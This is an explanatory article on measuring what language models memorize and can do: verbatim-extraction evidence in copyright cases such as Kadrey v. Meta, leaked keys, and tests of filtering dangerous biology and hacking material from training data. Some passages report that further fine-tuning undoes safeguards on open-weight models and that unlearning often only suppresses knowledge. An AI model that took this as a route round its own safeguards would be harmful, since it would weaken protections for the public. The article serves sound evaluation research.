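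A test for verbatim passages therefore suits news much better than fiction. GPT-4.1's retelling of *A Game of Thrones* scored zero in Ahmed and colleagues' test, but a court might still find that the retelling infringed. An image model's output can infringe without reproducing any training image, for example by showing a recognizable Super Mario in a new pose.

Verbatim tests can also count text that the plaintiff doesn't own. Some of the matches with Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were quotations from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. An expert has to remove such quotations, along with bare facts and standard copyright notices, before calculating how much of the author's own expression the model reproduced. A very short match may also be too trivial to infringe.

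The test should use the actual product with its normal filters, and the expert should record what the user typed. If the user asked the chatbot to write out a chapter, that request may affect who is responsible for the copy.

The EU's highest court is considering a related case referred by a Hungarian court. At the hearing, a judge asked whether chatbots carried a risk of "textual memorization". Google's lawyer accepted that it can't be completely ruled out in statistical systems but saw no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles, as Eunseo Hong reported for Courthouse News. An adviser to the court, whose opinion isn't binding, has since suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

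### Was training fair use?

Training requires first copying the works into a dataset, so copyright holders can have a copyright claim even if the model memorizes nothing. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the use of their books to train the Llama models. Meta didn't dispute that it had copied the books, but argued that the copying was fair use. In June 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed, based on the evidence before it.

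Memorization mattered to the court because if Llama could generate significant portions of the books, people might read those instead of buying the books. But Meta's expert couldn't get more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books out of any Llama model, even with prompts designed to extract them. The plaintiffs' expert got 50 tokens out of the most susceptible model in 60% of her tests, and conceded that it couldn't reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. The judge later referred to the 50-token limit as 50 words, but 50 tokens is about 37 words.

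For comparison, the judge cited the Google Books case, in which a court had allowed a search tool that could show users up to 16% of a book in scattered snippets. He noted that a continuous block of that size would raise a very different question. The length of the longest continuous passage therefore matters as much as the total percentage.

Researchers generated a nearly complete *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, and that result differs from the finding mostly because of the choice of book. J. K. Rowling wasn't one of the plaintiffs, and the same model had coverage of only 0.38% for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* at a probability of 0.01. When Lemley and Cooper gave it the first few sentences of that novel, it gave the hero's name, James Stark, which wasn't in the prompt, but made up the rest of the text.

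The versions of the models may also have differed. The judge credited further training by Meta that discouraged Llama from outputting copyrighted text, whereas the researchers used a version that isn't a chatbot. Test suffixes are usually 50 tokens long, and if the plaintiffs' expert used that length, her tests couldn't have recorded a longer passage. Given what she conceded, the 60% can't be the share of the books that she recovered. The ruling doesn't explain how she chose the passages.

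Coates was also one of the thirteen plaintiffs, and Cooper and colleagues found in their matched comparison that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. That figure doesn't contradict the court's finding about what users could read, because it includes passages with probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴, which nobody could obtain by sampling. It would matter more if the plaintiffs had asked the court to decide whether the model contained a copy, a question US courts have not yet addressed.

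The ruling binds only these thirteen authors, and the judge wrote that they had made the wrong arguments. He thought a more promising argument was that AI could flood the market with competing books. No memorization test can measure that harm, because a model could write many competing spy novels without copying a sentence from any existing one.

A US appeals court has since rejected a fair use defence for ROSS Intelligence, which used a competitor's case summaries to train a legal search tool. But the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

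### One novel under three measures

No published study has applied all three kinds of test to the same book and the same model, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a 100,000-word novel was in a chatbot's training data.

| Test | Result | Legal question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in the base model | 60% memorized by matched comparison; 15% extractable within 100,000 tries per passage | Does the model contain a copy? |
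| Recovery from the chatbot by an expert | 8,000 words (8%), including one passage of 1,200 words, for $40 | Was training fair use? |
| Search of 20 million ordinary conversations | Two passages of 30 words each | Did actual outputs infringe, and how often? |

Cooper and Grimmelmann would treat the 60% as strong evidence that the model contains a copy of much of the novel. Lemley and Cooper would look at how easily the text comes out, so the 15% is more relevant to them. A court might find that even 100,000 tries is too many. Haviv and colleagues would object to both figures because the tester supplied part of the novel before each passage.

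The 8% is half the Google Books figure, but a passage of 1,200 words could replace a whole scene for a reader. But few people would pay an expert $40 for 8% of a novel they could buy for less. The author's lawyers can also use this result for the first question, since the model must have memorized the 8,000 words if the expert's prompts didn't contain them.

The two short passages might be too trivial to infringe. If users have a billion conversations a week, the rate at which they appeared implies about 100 such passages a week, although a count of two is consistent with anywhere from about 12 to 360. For a claim based on outputs, the author's lawyers would need to show the court the passages themselves, because a rate can't establish what was copied.

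If the company then adds a perfect filter for the novel, the second and third results fall to zero, and the first stays at 60%. The filter would help the company defend against claims about outputs and perhaps help it argue fair use. It might also support an argument that a copy nobody can access is too trivial to infringe, but Lemley and Cooper note that accepting this argument would extend current law.

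### What an expert report should disclose

Haviv and colleagues want researchers to report what prior knowledge they used, whether similar outputs would arise without access to the original, and whether the similarity persists across different prompts. Those are sensible requirements for expert witnesses too. For another expert to check the result, the report should include:

- the edition of the work, and which matching passages are the plaintiff's own protected expression
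- the exact model or product, the date, and whether filters and web search were on
- every prompt, how much of the work it contained, and how the expert chose it
- the decoding settings, the number of tries including failures, the cost, and the reason for stopping
- the match rule, the number of matching words and the longest continuous passage, with results under one stricter and one looser rule
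- the same test on similar text that the model never saw
- the complete outputs, so that the other side can score them again

The summary of the evidence in *Kadrey* leaves out several of these items, which is why the 60% is so hard to interpret.

Testing a single book on an open-weight model is practical. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1% of Books3 on Llama models took more than a year of processor time, or roughly two days per book. At that rate, the whole collection would take more than 1,000 years on one processor. An author can therefore get a good estimate for her own book, but a developer can't feasibly test every work in its training data to find out which authors it would have to pay.

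## What to measure for dangerous training content

A model can help someone do harm without copying a sentence from its training data. Suppose a manual for repairing a harbour clock stands in for a dangerous document. One model has memorized the manual and can recite it but not explain it. Another was not trained on the manual but has learned enough about clocks from other pages to guide a beginner through the repair. An extraction test would flag only the first model, although the second is more useful to the beginner.

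Models can also produce dangerous answers by combining facts from documents that are harmless on their own. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, give the example of high school chemistry. Someone could use it to derive formulas for toxic molecules, but removing all of it from the training data would also remove much useful knowledge. Matching by meaning can catch a paraphrase of a known document, but not an answer that combines facts from many sources.

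Evaluations should mainly measure what someone can do with the model's help, and an extraction rate of zero is weak evidence of safety.

### Passwords and keys

Passwords and access keys for online services are an exception. Programmers sometimes leave them in published code, and a model trained on that code may memorize them. A paraphrase or a copy with one wrong character is useless, so the harm comes from exact recall.

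As with phone numbers, the tester should score each secret separately and report the highest probabilities. Long random keys hardly need controls. A key of 40 random letters and digits has about 5 × 10⁷¹ possible values, so a model that outputs it without having it in the prompt has almost certainly memorized it. But a model could guess a password made of a pet's name and a year, so passwords like that do need controls.

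Bogen and colleagues note that a model may still generate a phone number after its developer has removed all the training data about that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A model practically can't generate a long random key it hasn't seen, so removing every copy before training is enough. The owner can also make a leaked key harmless by replacing it, which isn't possible with dangerous knowledge.

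### Removing the material before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without documents related to biological threats. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote these to cover biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself.

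The full filter had two stages:

1. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms.
2. A small language model read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

The strong version skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The weak version did the same in the main phase but used both stages in the final phase, removing 5% of documents there. In a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. Even applying both stages throughout would have added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

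Guessing would score 25% on every test in this table.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP-Bio questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 questions that are easy to guess from the answer options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

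On the full set of questions, the strong filter removed a little under half of the model's advantage over guessing. When the researchers hid the options and compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer, the filter removed the entire advantage. The filter's measured effect can therefore depend heavily on the format of the test.

This is partly because many of the answers are easy to guess. Three other models all answered the 405 questions in the second row correctly from the answer choices alone, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the whole set. So a high score can overstate what a model knows.

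### What filtering withstood and what it didn't

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, and a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards that the developer added after the original training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after the original training. They acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much, about 0.05% of what the models had originally trained on.

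Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the biology questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous topics. Unrelated articles couldn't have taught the model that biology, so circuit breaking must have left much of the knowledge in place.

Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still use a text on a subject they knew little about. This is a serious limitation because many AI assistants can search the web. But if the information is easy to find, the user could have found it without the model, so the harm depends on how much the model adds to an ordinary search.

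These models were also small, and the results may not hold for much larger ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) is somewhat encouraging on this point. Rathi and Radford removed medical text, as a harmless substitute for dangerous text, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their best method removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

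Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model with only about 1/7,000 of the training compute, or about 1/30 when whole documents were removed instead. But the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a more capable model might work out more of the missing knowledge from the remaining text.

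### Hacking skills in a much larger model

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot compared two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. One was trained with material related to cyberattacks, and Moonshot removed that material from the training data of the other, which it released. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

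The filtering undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, although the doubling of the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, makes it look effective. The first comparison matters more for judging danger, because a model that solves 81% of such tasks is still very capable.

According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the two versions would succeed in about 54% and 43% of single attempts. The gap would be 12 percentage points with one attempt and less than half a point with ten. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gap probably wouldn't shrink that fast as attempts were added, but a score of this kind means little without the number of attempts.

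Maier infers that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filtering couldn't have removed anything the base had already learned. Moonshot also kept general coding tasks in the training data, and finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same skill as finding one to fix. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise scientific facts because only a small share of documents contain them. A skill a model can learn from almost any code is much harder to filter out.

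### Hiding knowledge after training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so developers would prefer to make a finished model forget. Researchers call this machine unlearning, but Bogen and colleagues point out that the term covers two goals, removal and suppression. Removal means eliminating the influence of certain training data, most reliably by training a new model without it. Most unlearning methods for language models only do suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely through extra training or an output filter.

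Developers usually test these methods by asking the model about the forbidden subject, so a model that has merely learned to refuse or to answer badly will pass. Circuit breaking did better than filtering on some of O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, but no longer did after they trained the models on Wikipedia articles.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", recommends comparing a model after unlearning with one retrained without the data. It describes a model that has learned to solve a type of problem from a set of examples. If the developer only suppresses the examples, the model can still solve new problems of that type, whereas a model retrained without them cannot. A test that checks only whether the model repeats the examples would miss this difference.

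Even retraining doesn't guarantee safety. Bogen and colleagues stress that danger also depends on what users already know and what they do with the model's answers. For example, someone may already have instructions for making something dangerous and need the model only to explain a difficult step.

### From test questions to practical help

Multiple-choice tests are also a poor guide to how much help a real user would get. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the participants did with them, so the participants weren't getting all the help the models could give.

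Laboratory work gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group had the internet and AI models without safety filters, and the other had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked on tasks chosen to model the steps needed to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

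Nine successes are too few to show that AI made no difference. The data are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to about 2.6 times as likely. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that it helped somewhat. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so neither can show how much current models would help.

### Measuring a user's chance of success

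A better measure would be the share of realistic users who complete a harmful task within a stated time. Testers would substitute a harmless task that requires similar skills. They would compare users who have only web search, users who also have the model, and users who have a version trained without the dangerous material. The results in this example are invented, and each user had 40 hours.

| What the user has | Success with safeguards on | Success with safeguards off |
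|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 6% | 6% |
| Web search and the filtered model | 8% | 14% |
| Web search and the unfiltered model | 9% | 22% |

With safeguards off, the unfiltered model adds 16 percentage points to what users can achieve with search, and the filtered model adds 8. Filtering out the dangerous training text would therefore remove about half of the added danger, while the rest comes from the model's general abilities. An extraction rate couldn't separate the effect of the dangerous text from that of general ability.

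The column with safeguards on is the better guide to a commercial chatbot, as long as the safeguards hold. The column with safeguards off matters more for open-weight models, because developers can't stop people from modifying them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the US and UK governments tested Kimi K3 against closed American models with their safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. The test is a fair comparison of what the models can do, but not of what the public can get from them.

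For hacking, the model can attempt the whole task itself, so testers don't always need human participants. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that in one of the governments' tests, a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Counting steps is useful even when no model finishes the attack.

Trials with people have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6% and 22% in the example, researchers would need roughly 70 people in each group. To detect the effect of filtering, the difference between 14% and 22%, they would need roughly 360 in each. Hong and colleagues had 76 and 77 people in their groups, and their trial took eight weeks.

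Neither of the two studies with human participants included a filtered model. The models from *Deep Ignorance* are available, but they are probably too weak to help anyone much, with or without the filter. A developer could train two versions of a stronger model from a shared base, as Moonshot apparently did, but comparing them would measure only the effect of the later training data. Measuring the effect of all the dangerous text would require training a second large model from scratch.
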